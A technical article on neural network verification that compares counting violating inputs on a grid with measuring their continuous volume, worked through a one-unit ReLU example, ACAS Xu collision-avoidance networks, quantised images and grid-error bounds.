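# Counting or Measuring a Neural Network's Violating Inputs: Grid Points versus Continuous Volume

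## The violating set and the two ways to size it

Neural network verification tries to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some range. Proof matters most where a network controls something physical. A standard test case is ACAS Xu, an airborne collision avoidance system of 45 networks, each with five inputs and five output scores. Testing cannot prove such a network safe, because its inputs vary continuously and nobody can try them all. Most verification tools therefore search for a proof, and report either that the requirement holds over the whole range or that some input breaks it. Since 2019 researchers have also tried to measure how much of the range breaks the requirement, first for binarised networks, whose weights take only two values, and later for networks in general. The measurement can be a count of points on a grid or a volume in a continuous space.

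### A network and a property

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple function to the results. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a toy example from *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), the input (1, 0) gives the weighted sums 5 and −1, ReLU turns these into 5 and 0, and a last weighted sum gives the output −5.

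A network with a single ReLU unit is enough to show the difference between counting and measuring. It takes two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and computes

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

For the input (0.1, 0.2), the weighted sum is 0.7, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the output is 0.2. For (0.9, 0.8), the sum is −0.7, ReLU returns 0, and the output is −0.5.

A property consists of a condition on the inputs, which defines the region of interest, and a condition on the outputs, which defines a violation. Verification papers call these the precondition P and the postcondition Q. Q is usually the negation of the desired behaviour, so an input in the region is a violating input if its output satisfies Q. For the example network, the region is the unit square and the output should stay negative, so Q is y ≥ 0.

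Real requirements often compare several outputs. Under one ACAS Xu property, the score for "clear of conflict" must never be the highest of the five when the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself. Adding a layer that computes a margin between the outputs, positive exactly when the property holds, reduces such requirements to the one-output form, as Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*.

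### The yes/no question

Given a network and a property, the DNN-Verification (deep neural network verification) problem is to determine whether the region contains at least one violating input. A verifier returns SAT (satisfiable) when it finds a violating input, called a counterexample, and UNSAT when it proves that there is none. For the example network the answer is SAT, and a verifier could return (0, 0) as the counterexample, since the output there is 1/2.

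Given enough time, a complete verifier always reaches one of these two answers, but simpler tools may not. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with interval propagation, which pushes ranges of inputs through the layers to bound the output. In its example, the computed range runs from −5 to 9. This proves that the output never exceeds 10 but leaves open whether it always stays below 5, because the computed range can be wider than the true one. Splitting the input region and bounding each piece separately tightens the ranges.

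Time is the practical limit even for complete tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that a tool earned ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and earned nothing for a timeout or an "unknown". Earlier editions let counterexamples violate the constraints by a small fixed tolerance, which changed the problem, because a property can hold on the stated region and fail on a slightly larger one. In 2026 a counterexample's input had to meet the specification exactly. If its output met the violation condition only to within 0.0001, it still earned full points but could not overturn another tool's proof.

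One of the example network's borderline inputs is (0.3, 0.2), where the output is exactly 0 and therefore a violation. But binary number formats can't store 0.3 or 0.2 exactly, so the computed output can fall on either side of 0.

### From one violating input to all of them

An engineer learns little from a SAT answer about how bad a network is. If the constant 1/2 in the example network became 0.99, the violating inputs would shrink to a corner where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.01, and their area would fall from 0.125 to 0.00005, but a verifier would return SAT for both versions. Marzari and colleagues give this as a main reason for counting. Developers can use a count to rank models that have all failed the yes/no test, and they can try to reduce it during training.

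What they count are the elements of the violating set, which contains every input in the region whose output violates the property. For a network N with conditions P and Q,

$$\Gamma = \{\, x \mid P(x) \text{ and } Q(N(x)) \,\}.$$

Their #DNN-Verification problem takes the same input as the yes/no problem and has as its answer the cardinality |Γ|, the number of elements in that set. From it they define the violation rate:

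$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{|\Gamma|}{|\{\, x \mid P(x) \,\}|}.$$

Both definitions use numbers of points and assume that the input space is discrete. The paper acknowledges that networks can handle continuous inputs but makes this assumption "without loss of generality", arguing that the grid can be as fine as the number of decimal digits a machine can represent. Its example uses two decimal digits, so each of the two inputs has 101 possible values and the grid has 10,201 points. Of these, 8,951 violate the property, which gives a violation rate of 87.7%.

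Over real numbers, the definition would give no usable figure for most networks. Any region with positive area contains infinitely many points, and the violating set inside it usually does too. Its cardinality is then infinite, and the violation rate is infinity divided by infinity. Exceptions include violating sets that are empty or consist of isolated points. For example, if only outputs of at least 1/2 counted as violations, the example network would have a single violating input, (0, 0), and its violating set would have a cardinality of 1 and an area of zero. Outside such cases, a finite figure requires either a grid or a volume.

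### Grid quantities and volume quantities

Take a region B that is a box, with input i running from $a_i$ to $b_i$. The grid step δ is the distance between neighbouring points along one input axis of an evenly spaced grid. If δ divides every side of the box exactly and the grid includes both ends, the number of grid points is

$$|G_\delta| = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left( \frac{b_i - a_i}{\delta} + 1 \right).$$

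The grid count is the number of these points that lie in the violating set, and the grid share divides it by the number of grid points in the region:

$$\text{grid count} = |\Gamma \cap G_\delta|, \qquad \text{grid share} = \frac{|\Gamma \cap G_\delta|}{|G_\delta|}.$$

The volume share needs no grid. It is the volume of the violating set (an area when there are two inputs) divided by the volume of the region:

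$$\text{volume share} = \frac{\mathrm{Vol}(\Gamma)}{\mathrm{Vol}(B)}.$$

The grid share is the chance that a grid point picked uniformly at random violates the property, and the volume share is the same chance for a point picked uniformly from the whole box. Each share gives the chance of a violation in operation only if the network's actual inputs follow the corresponding uniform distribution.

A count of violating grid points is hard to interpret without the size of the grid. For one ACAS Xu network, Marzari and colleagues report a violation rate of at least 2.35% and add that, with three decimal digits, this amounts to at least 23,547 violating points. That figure is 2.35% of 1,001 × 1,001, the size of a grid over two inputs that each run from 0 to 1. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and a grid with 1,001 values for each would have about 10¹⁵ points. The percentage may well be sound,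 but the count does not fit the network.

The literature uses "violation rate" for both the share of volume and the share of points, so a percentage alone can be ambiguous. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, introduced the term as the percentage of the input area that causes a violation, which is a volume share. The 2023 definition made it a ratio of point counts, but several later papers still describe the 2023 work in terms of volume. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, present #DNN-Verification as the problem of computing the volume of the violating inputs, and *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) gives the violation rate as the ratio of unsafe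 regions to total input volume.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) link the two readings explicitly in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*. They state that a non-empty set in a continuous space has infinitely many points (true in general, though not of the single-point set above), and so treat cardinality as "a proxy for the volume". Cardinality becomes finite once the space is discretised. Its accuracy as a proxy depends on the grid, and the example network shows that the error can be large.

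### The example network, counted and measured

The output of the example network is at least 0 exactly when ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) is at least 1/2. ReLU returns a positive number only by leaving its argument unchanged, so the condition becomes 1 − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1/2, or

$$x_1 + x_2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Within the unit square this is a right triangle with corners (0, 0), (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2). Its area is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. The square has area 1, so the volume share is 12.5%.

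A grid with step 0.1 on the same square gives each input 11 values (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1), which makes 121 points. When x₁ = 0, the six points with x₂ from 0 to 0.5 violate. When x₁ = 0.1, five points violate, and the number drops by one at each step until only x₂ = 0 is left at x₁ = 0.5. The grid count is 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21, and the grid share is 21/121, or 17.4%.

Both figures are correct, and they differ because of the edges. If each grid point stands for the square of side 0.1 centred on it, the 21 violating squares cover an area of 0.21, while the triangle covers 0.125. The squares cover more because 15 of the 21 points lie on the triangle's edge, and at least half of each of their squares falls outside it. The 121 squares also extend past the edge of the region, covering 1.21 in total, but this excess is proportionally much smaller and does not cancel the first.

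Unlike the area, the count also depends on whether points on the boundary are included. Six of the 21 points lie on the slanted edge, where the output is exactly 0. If only y > 0 counted as a violation, the grid share would fall to 15/121, or 12.4%, but the volume share would stay at 12.5% because the edge has no area. The strict grid share is close to the volume share only by coincidence for this triangle and step. The gap between the grid and volume shares narrows on finer grids, but a fixed step can still badly misjudge a small violating set. For the version of the network with the constant 0.99, the grid with step 0.1 contains one violating point, a share of 0.8%, while the volume share is 0.005%.

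The right figure for this network depends on its inputs. If the network takes its inputs from a sensor that reports only in tenths, exactly 17.4% of the possible readings violate the property. If the inputs vary continuously, the violating share is 12.5% of the input volume, and the grid result is a poor estimate of it.

Both numbers can be hard to compute. A grid with 11 values per input has 121 points for two inputs and 161,051 for five, and finer steps make the growth much steeper. The exact counter that Marzari and colleagues built for the 2023 problem works with whole boxes instead of visiting every point. It halves the region repeatedly, calling a verifier on each piece, until every piece is entirely violating or entirely safe. On networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units it needed between 196 and 234 minutes, and on networks with five or ten inputs it had not finished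 after 24 hours. Marzari and colleagues also proved that the problem is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions, so a fast exact method for all networks is unlikely. This procedure can't compute an exact volume even for the example network. The triangle's slanted edge cuts through some of the boxes after every round of halving, so on continuous inputs the procedure never stops.

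## Deciding which inputs the network can receive

The example network's violating share is 17.4% if its inputs arrive in tenths and 12.5% if they vary continuously. Which case applies depends on the steps before the network, and can't be determined from the network's weights. These steps include the sensor or file that supplies a reading, the program that converts and scales it, and the rules for when the network runs.

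### Tracing a reading to the network

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes ACAS Xu as a system with seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Only the first five enter a network. The other two, with nine and five possible values, select which of the 45 networks runs. In Bak and Tran's model, a program computes the distance and the angles from positions and headings. Beyond 60,760 feet the system commands "clear of conflict" without using a network, so a region that included larger distances would contain points that no network receives.

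The next step is scaling, which varies from one program to another. An 8-bit image file stores each pixel value as a whole number i from 0 to 255. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) lists three common conversions: i/255 − 0.5, 2i/255 − 1, and i minus a mean value. One grey level is therefore 1/255, 2/255 or 1 in the network's units. A grid with step 0.001 would put 1,001, 2,001 or about 255,000 values on an axis where only 256 can occur.

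If S is the set of readings that can occur and T is the preprocessing, the network can receive the inputs in T(S). A count can refer to readings in S or to inputs in T(S), and the two counts differ when T merges several readings into one input, as rounding does.

For the example network, four input sets give these results:

| Inputs the network can receive | Violating inputs | Violating share |
|---|---|---|
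| Both inputs any number from 0 to 1 | a triangle of area 1/8 | 12.5% |
| Both inputs 8-bit values divided by 255 | 8,256 of 65,536 pairs | 12.6% |
| Both inputs 0 or 1 | 1 of 4 pairs | 25% |
| x₁ any number from 0 to 1, x₂ either 0 or 1 | x₁ ≤ 1/2 if x₂ = 0, none if x₂ = 1 | 50% and 0%, or 25% on average |

In the 8-bit case, a pair (i, j) violates the property when i + j is at most 127.5. No two whole numbers add up to 127.5, so it makes no difference whether boundary points count as violations.

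In research on counting the solutions of constraints, the choice between volume and a count also depends on the type of variable. Zhang, Ge and Ma (2020), in *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints*, use volume for linear constraints over real numbers and a count for those over integers.

### 8-bit images

A network that classifies image files can only receive inputs that lie on a grid. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. That is too many to list, but a grid count over these images is still a number of actual files that the network gets wrong, and an engineer can open any of them. Marzari and colleagues name two uses that require a list of violating inputs rather than just a percentage: blocking unsafe actions on those inputs while the system runs, and adding the inputs to the training data.

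Most image properties cover a small neighbourhood of one image, in which each pixel may change by at most some radius. Authors often state the radius on the 0–1 scale, where it need not be a whole number of grey levels. A radius of 0.3 is 76.5 levels, but a stored pixel can move by only 76. Bu and colleagues measured the effect of this difference on the fast gradient sign method, an attack that changes pixels by a fixed amount to make the network err. On 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the attack's success rate fell from 98.61% to 98.58% after the altered images were converted back to whole grey levels. It did not fall when the radius was set to 76/255. The effect is small here, but a count must use the right number of points, and a pixel far enough from both ends of the scale has 153 possible values within 76 levels.

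The network's inputs lie on the grid only if no later step produces values between the levels. If the program resizes an image after loading it, interpolation can create such values, and the 256 levels per pixel then no longer cover every input the network can receive.

### Binary inputs

When every input is a bit, the input set is finite and there is no grid step to choose. The first guaranteed counts for neural networks were made in this setting. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) encoded binarised networks and their properties as logical formulas and counted the solutions approximately. With their default settings, the count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with a probability of at least 80%.

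For one experiment they shrank the MNIST images to 10 × 10 pixels and turned each pixel into a bit. They asked how many images within two flipped pixels of a test image the network misclassifies. For the architecture with a single block of 100 units, the average over 30 test images was 561, or 11.10%. That is a percentage of the 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 images with at most two flips, not of all 2¹⁰⁰ binary images. Their rows for three, four and five flips instead cover images with exactly that many flips. At five flips the average was about 16.8 million misclassified images, or 22.27%.

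These are counts of 100-bit images, and they do not translate into counts of the original greyscale pictures because many different pictures become the same 100 bits. Marzari and colleagues also point out that binarising a general network does not, in general, preserve its violating inputs, so one cannot use the binarised copy's count for the original network.

Some bit patterns may also stand for nothing. Baluta and colleagues trained other networks on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They divided the numerical attributes into groups and encoded each record as 66 bits. Race had five categories and took three bits, which left three of the eight possible codes without a meaning. They excluded these codes through the property. Otherwise, three of every eight bit patterns would have contained a meaningless race code. Anyone who reports a share has to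 remove such patterns from the denominator as well.

Later tools work on the same kind of input. *BDD4BNN* (2021) analyses networks with values of +1 and −1 using binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that represent yes/no functions. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) reports certified counts for 86% of its queries, while the baseline could fully certify 4%.

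Baluta and colleagues note that weighted counting, which gives each input its own probability, could remove the assumption that all inputs are equally likely, but they left it to future work. The assumption is false for census records, where some combinations of age, education and occupation are far more common than others.

### Physical measurements

Distances, speeds and angles vary continuously, so any grid over them is an approximation. Marzari and colleagues treat the choice of grid as harmless. Corsi and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2023 paper, repeat its definition of the count but interpret the result differently. They say that because a neural network's inputs are typically continuous, the number of violating points "should be viewed as the portion of the input space" that contains violating inputs.

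The grid and continuous readings are closer than their definitions suggest. Marzari and colleagues write that their method would not need a grid if its verifier handled continuous values, and they describe the result of their exact counter as the ratio of the unsafe areas to the original input area. So even in the 2023 paper, the percentage can be read as a share of the input volume. The number of violating points, however, is defined only once someone has picked a grid.

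For continuous measurements, the violating share of the volume, which Corsi and colleagues measure, is the better default. Their navigation robot has 17 inputs, 15 of them lidar distances, all scaled to the range 0 to 1. A three-decimal grid over those inputs has about 10⁵¹ points. An engineer would learn only that the share is "about 1%" from a count of 10⁴⁹ violating points, and one more decimal would multiply that count by 10¹⁷. The volume share doesn't depend on a grid step. It also stays the same when someone rescales an axis by a constant factor, because the violating set and the region stretch equally.

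A volume share still depends on the choice of coordinates. ACAS Xu networks receive the intruder's position as a distance and an angle. If both are uniformly distributed, half of the volume lies at distances below 30,380 feet, which is half the maximum. On a map, a circle of that radius covers a quarter of the area within range. A violating set close to the aircraft therefore has a larger share in the network's coordinates than on the map. For the property φ₂, in which the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away, the distortion is at most about 9%, but it can be large for a region that extends to distance zero.

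A finite set is the right choice for a physical quantity when the system works with rounded values. A sensor may report only in tenths, or a designer can add a step that rounds the inputs before the network. The resulting values need not be evenly spaced. Bak and Tran round the positions of the aircraft and then compute the distance and angle from the rounded positions. If relative positions come in steps of 500 feet, the smallest distances above zero are 500, 707, 1,000 and 1,118 feet. An evenly spaced grid over distance would include values that never occur and miss some that do. The count should therefore run over the rounded positions, converting each one to a distance and angle.

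### Mixed inputs

Many networks receive both continuous and discrete inputs. Corsi and colleagues trained agents to play Jumping World, a game of crossing a field of cells while avoiding obstacles. The network has eight inputs: two noisy position coordinates, four sensor readings that indicate whether an obstacle lies in each direction, and two coordinates of the target. The position is continuous and the sensor readings are bits. If the target always sits exactly on a cell, its coordinates are discrete too.

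A single count can't describe such a set, because every sensor pattern with any violating area has infinitely many violating positions. A single volume over all eight inputs doesn't work either, because it includes readings such as 0.4 from sensors that only give 0 or 1. In the last row of the table, where x₂ is a bit, the example network violates the property on half of the inputs with x₂ = 0 and on none with x₂ = 1, but a plain volume over the square gives 12.5%.

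A sound answer gives one volume share for each discrete combination. To combine them into one number, each combination d gets a weight $w_d$, and the weights add up to 1:

$$\text{mixed share} = \sum_{d} w_d \, \frac{\mathrm{Vol}(\Gamma_d)}{\mathrm{Vol}(B_d)}$$

Here $B_d$ is the region of continuous inputs for combination d, and $\Gamma_d$ is its violating part. Using equal weights means treating all combinations as equally common, which is often wrong. In ACAS Xu the discrete combinations are the 45 networks, and only five of them are used when the two aircraft fly at the same altitude. According to Marzari and colleagues, φ₂ fails on 34 of the 45, so the violating share for the whole system depends on how often each network runs.

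Categories need particular care because the distances between their numeric codes mean nothing. If a program codes five occupations as 1 to 5, a continuous volume includes the values between 2 and 3, which no person can have. Ages in whole years are also discrete, but treating them as continuous does less harm because the values in between have a meaning.

### Violations that only one form finds

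The choice of input set can change whether a violation exists, as well as the size of the violating set. Suppose both inputs of the example network are 8-bit values divided by 255, and the region contains every point within 0.4 grey levels of (64, 64). The output at (64, 64) is about −0.002, which is safe. The output at the real-valued point (63.6, 63.6), also in grey levels, is about +0.001, which violates the property. A verifier that works over real numbers therefore returns SAT, and violating points make up 7.0% of the region's area. But (64, 64) is the only 8-bit input in the region, so the grid count is zero, and rounding the counterexample gives (64, 64) again.

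This region is artificially small. With a radius of one full grey level, it contains nine 8-bit pairs, three of which violate. In larger networks, however, rounding can destroy most of the counterexamples a tool finds. Bu and colleagues tested this on 20 tools with default settings. They had each tool find violating images in real numbers, converted the images back to whole pixel values, and ran the classifier again. One tool, an attack, searches for the smallest change in Euclidean distance that makes a network assign a chosen wrong class. On 100 photographs from the ImageNet collection, it succeeded every time before conversion and 10% of the time afterwards.

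Carlini and Wagner, who designed this attack, had expected much less damage. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they wrote that rounding would "slightly degrade" the result, and they described a repair that searches nearby whole-number images by changing one pixel at a time. They also explained that rounding matters for their method because its changes are so small, while it rarely matters for an attack that changes pixels by 10%. Bu and colleagues warn that their comparison between tools may be unfair because datasets and settings differed. Their study dates from 2019, and newer tools may do better.

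The same test included MIPVerify, a complete verifier. It returned counterexamples for 42 of 100 MNIST images, but none was still a counterexample after conversion to 8 bits. A SAT answer over real numbers therefore doesn't settle whether any 8-bit image violates the property. The network might still be unsafe on those 42 images, because another 8-bit image in the same region could violate the property. Bu and colleagues conclude that complete verifiers of this kind are complete for real-valued inputs but not for classifiers of stored images.

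Rounding inside the network's own arithmetic aside, a proof that no real-valued point in a region violates the property also covers every 8-bit image in that region, because each image is one of those points. Corsi and colleagues expect far fewer adversarial inputs in purely discrete settings, because a small change has to land exactly on a permitted value. They added position noise to Jumping World partly to make the input space continuous, and they call this somewhat artificial.

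The count can also be positive when the volume is zero. For example, with a threshold of 1/2 on the example network's output, the only violating input is (0, 0). An 8-bit count includes this point, but a single point has zero volume.

### Checking a published count

Marzari and colleagues derive a count of 23,547 violating points for an ACAS Xu network from a violation rate of at least 2.35%. That count fits a grid over two inputs. The correct count depends on the region and can be calculated from published bounds. The results below are a recalculation and do not appear in their paper.

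The simplest correction keeps the three-decimal precision and lets all five inputs range from 0 to 1. The grid then has 1,001⁵ points, and 2.35% of them is about 2.4 × 10¹³, a billion times the published figure.

But φ₂ covers only part of the input space. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) gives its bounds: a distance of at least 55,947.691 feet, an own speed of at least 1,145 feet per second and an intruder speed of at most 60. Bak and Tran give the valid ranges, which are 0 to 60,760 feet for the distance, 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the own speed, 0 to 1,200 for the intruder's speed, and a full circle for each angle. If the scaling gives each valid range a length of 1, the box for φ₂ has sides of about 0.079, 1, 1, 0.05 and 0.05. With a step of 0.001 and the valid ranges running from 0 to 1, the number of grid points is

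$$80 \times 1{,}001 \times 1{,}001 \times 51 \times 51 \approx 2.1 \times 10^{11}.$$

A share of 2.35% is then about 4.9 × 10⁹ points. Marzari and colleagues also give an upper bound of 5.22%, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ points. Slightly different scaling constants would change these counts a little but not their order of magnitude. The larger uncertainty is that the multiplication assumes the grid share equals the published rate. The triangle in the example network showed how far a grid share can be from a volume share.

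The percentage of violating inputs also depends on the region. The φ₂ box makes up about 0.02% of the volume of all valid inputs, so the 2.35% of the box that violates the property is roughly five millionths of the whole input space. Both figures describe the same violating set, so a report that gives either one has to state which region it is measured against.

None of the counts is the number of situations an aircraft could encounter. The step of 0.001 equals about 61 feet of distance, 0.36 degrees of angle, and a little over 1 foot per second of speed. These values follow from the scaling of the inputs and are unrelated to the accuracy of any onboard instrument.

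## Setting the grid step

When a network's inputs vary continuously, the analyst has to choose the grid step, because neither the network nor the property determines it. Marzari and colleagues used 0.001 for ACAS Xu because it balanced running time and accuracy well. A different step would have given a different count of violating points and a somewhat different share. The example network is simple enough to show exactly how large these differences are and where they come from.

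### The example network on finer grids

Three grids give these counts and shares for the example network's triangle, whose volume share is 12.5%:

| Grid step | Grid points | Points with y ≥ 0 | Share | Points with y > 0 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 21 | 17.36% | 15 | 12.40% |
| 0.01 | 10,201 | 1,326 | 13.00% | 1,275 | 12.50% |
| 0.001 | 1,002,001 | 125,751 | 12.55% | 125,250 | 12.50% |

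With the non-strict inequality, y ≥ 0, the share is too high by 4.86 percentage points at the first step, 0.50 at the second and 0.05 at the third. A step ten times finer makes the error about ten times smaller. With the strict inequality, the error is at most about 0.1 points even on the coarsest grid.

Both patterns follow from simple formulas. If a grid has k steps a side and k is even, (k + 2)(k + 4)/8 points satisfy y ≥ 0 and k(k + 2)/8 points satisfy y > 0. Dividing by the (k + 1)² points of the grid, and writing δ for the step 1/k, gives

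$$\frac{(k+2)(k+4)}{8(k+1)^2} \approx \frac18 + \frac{\delta}{2}, \qquad \frac{k(k+2)}{8(k+1)^2} = \frac18\left(1 - \frac{1}{(k+1)^2}\right).$$

The strict share's error shrinks with the square of the step only because two errors cancel. The strict count leaves out points on the triangle's slanted edge but includes those on its other two sides, so it is slightly too high for the triangle's area. The whole grid also has slightly too many points for the square's area, and for this triangle both counts are too high by nearly the same percentage. For other triangles the percentages differ. If only outputs above 0.2 counted as violations, the violating set would be x₁ + x₂ < 0.3, with an area of 4.5%, but the strict share at step 0.1 would be 6/121, or 5.0%.

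A finer grid can also give a worse answer. With 9, 10, 11 and 12 steps a side, the non-strict share is 15.0%, 17.4%, 14.6% and 16.6% respectively. An even number of steps puts grid points exactly on the slanted edge, and the non-strict count includes them as violations. With an odd number, no point lies on that edge, and the strict and non-strict counts are the same.

### Why the error comes from the boundary

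*Approximate Counting in SMT and Value Estimation for Probabilistic Programs* (Chistikov, Dimitrova and Majumdar, 2014) gives a one-dimensional example of the same gap. The example is the set of numbers x from 1 to 10 for which some y from 1 to 10 satisfies 2x + y ≤ 6. The only whole numbers in the set are 1 and 2, so the count is 2, while the real numbers in it form the interval from 1 to 2.5, which has length 1.5. For an interval, the two figures never differ by more than 1, because only the two ends can cause a difference. With more inputs, the boundary is a curve or a surface, and the number of grid points near it grows as the grid gets finer.

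We can bound the error using the same squares centred on the grid points, which become cubes of side δ when there are more than two inputs. The cubes around the violating points have a total volume of δⁿ times the grid count, where n is the number of inputs. Errors arise only where an input x violates the property and its nearest grid point doesn't, or vice versa. In both cases the straight line from x to the grid point crosses the boundary of the violating set. That line is at most half the cube's diagonal, or √n·δ/2, so all the errors lie within this distance of the boundary.

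Let S be the surface area of the boundary, or its perimeter when there are two inputs. For a small step, the layer has a volume of about S√n·δ/2 on each side. Errors on the inner side make the total too small and errors on the outer side make it too large, so

$$\left|\,\delta^n \cdot \text{grid count} - \mathrm{Vol}(\Gamma)\,\right| \;\lesssim\; \frac{\sqrt n}{2}\,\delta\, S.$$

The triangle's perimeter is 1.71, so for a step of 0.1 the right-hand side is about 0.12. The actual error is 0.21 − 0.125 = 0.085. The grid share has a second error, because the number of points in the whole region differs from its volume. This error also shrinks in proportion to the step.

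The error bound depends as much on the violating set's surface area as on the grid step, so an engineer who knows only the set's volume can't tell how fine the grid should be. If the set consisted of 100 separate small squares with the same total area as the triangle, its boundary would be about eight times as long, and the step would have to be eight times finer to give the same bound.

One can also count the cells that the boundary cuts. *Cells in the box and a hyperplane* (2020) deals with a single flat boundary through an n-dimensional grid with N cells per side. Such a boundary cuts at most about a constant times Nⁿ⁻¹ of the Nⁿ cells, so the share of cut cells is at most about a constant times the step, 1/N.

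The same step is less accurate for a network with more inputs. If the example network had five inputs and computed y = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − x₄ − x₅) − 1/2, its volume share would be 1/3,840, or 0.026%. Steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 would give grid shares of 0.156%, 0.0331% and 0.0267%, which are too high by a factor of six, by 27% and by 2.5%. With two inputs, the grid shares are too high by 39%, 4% and 0.4%. For a small step δ, the relative error in networks of this form with n inputs is about n²δ, which is 4δ for two inputs and 25δ for five.

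### Ehrhart's formula and the theorem of Kannan and Vempala

In the 1960s the French mathematician Eugène Ehrhart found the formula behind counts like those in the table. It applies to a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides, whose corners all have whole-number coordinates. If one enlarges the polytope P by a whole number t, the number of whole-number points inside it is a polynomial in t:

$$L(t) = \mathrm{Vol}(P)\,t^n + c_{n-1}\,t^{n-1} + \dots + 1.$$

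The coefficient $c_{n-1}$ is half the boundary's surface area, with each side measured in units that depend on how densely grid points lie on it. The triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), enlarged by a factor of t, contains t²/2 + 3t/2 + 1 grid points. The first term is the enlarged triangle's area in grid squares, and the second is the boundary error. Placing a grid with step δ over the example network's violating set is equivalent to enlarging this triangle by t = 1/(2δ). The counts for t = 5, 50 and 500 are 21, 1,326 and 125,751.

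When the corners don't fall on grid points, all the coefficients except the area term's change from one grid to the next. The count is k²/8 + 3k/4 + 1 for even k and k²/8 + k/2 + 3/8 for odd k.

Combining two grids so that their boundary errors cancel is a common way to improve an estimate, but it doesn't always work. With 10 and 20 steps a side, the shares are 17.36% and 14.97%. Doubling the second and subtracting the first gives 12.6%, close to the true share. The same calculation with 9 and 18 steps gives 15.5%, which is worse than the 15.0% from 9 steps alone. The method is risky for real networks because the corners of their violating sets rarely fall on round numbers.

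Ehrhart's formula doesn't say when a grid is fine enough. Kannan and Vempala (1997), in *Sampling Lattice Points*, gave a condition based on the largest ball that fits inside the polytope. Shaw, Sarkar and Meel (2025), in *Efficient Volume Computation for SMT Formulas*, restate the theorem with its constants. Measure all lengths in grid steps, let the polytope have f sides, and choose a number η between 0 and 1. If the polytope contains a ball with a radius of at least

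$$8n\sqrt{\ln(2f/\eta)},$$

then its volume is at least (1 − η)/2 times and at most (1 + η) times its number of grid points. Even for a tiny η, the volume could be only about half the count. The theorem therefore guarantees agreement to within a constant factor, as Zhang and colleagues also describe it. They add that counterexamples rule out using a volume to approximate a count to arbitrary precision.

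Shaw and colleagues prove a tighter version that also covers unions of polytopes. It applies to ReLU networks because they are linear on any region where no unit switches on or off, which makes their violating sets unions of polytopes. If the polytopes have r sides in total and each contains a ball with a radius of at least (16n/η)√ln(4r/η), the volume of the union is within a factor of 1 ± η of the number of grid points it contains.

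The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. For the example network's triangle and η = 0.1, it requires the largest circle that fits inside the triangle to have a radius of at least 700 steps. That radius is 0.146, so the condition allows a step of at most about 0.0002. A step of 0.01 is already small enough, since the triangle's area is 94% of the area estimated from its grid count. For the five-input version, the condition requires about 27,000 steps a side, while 300 are enough in practice.

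Shaw and colleagues' program uses the condition to choose a number of decimal places. It finds the largest ball inside each polytope and uses the precision that the thinnest polytope needs, which would be four decimals for the triangle and five for the five-input version. One thin polytope among thousands can therefore set the step for the whole violating set. Round sets also need finer grids when there are more inputs. According to *Approximate Set Union Via Approximate Randomization* (2018), the number of grid points in an n-dimensional ball is easy to approximate to within a factor of 1 + β once the radius exceeds 2n^1.5/β steps. For β = 0.1, that is 57 steps with two inputs and 224 with five.

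Chistikov and colleagues use an older rule by Dyer and Frieze that does not need a ball. It divides the unit cube into small cubes, s along each side, and bounds the total volume of the small cubes that flat boundaries cut. With n inputs and m boundaries, this volume is at most e if s is at least mn²/e. The five-input example network has one slanted boundary, and the rule calls for 960,000 cubes along each side to keep the error within 10% of the violating volume.

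The rule gives a grid too fine to visit every point when the description of the violating set includes hidden variables, such as the values inside a network. Chistikov and colleagues extend the rule to such descriptions, but m then becomes 2ᵖ⁺²ⁿ, where p is the number of basic conditions. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units and needs at least one condition for each, so the rule would require more than 2³⁰⁰ cubes a side. Their algorithm can still use such a grid because it stores only the position of a cube, which takes a few hundred bits per input.

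### Strict and non-strict inequalities

Counting y = 0 as a violation doesn't change the example network's volume share, but including the boundary value does matter at some other thresholds, because a ReLU network's output can be constant over a whole area. The example network's output is exactly −1/2 wherever x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, so the volume share would be 50% if outputs of −1/2 or less counted as violations and 0% if only outputs below −1/2 did. At step 0.1, the grid shares would be 54.5% and 0%.

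Few people would choose −1/2 as a threshold for this network, but the problem can easily arise with other networks. A network whose last operation is a ReLU often outputs exactly 0 over large parts of its input space, and 0 is a natural threshold. A property should therefore state whether an output equal to the threshold counts as a violation.

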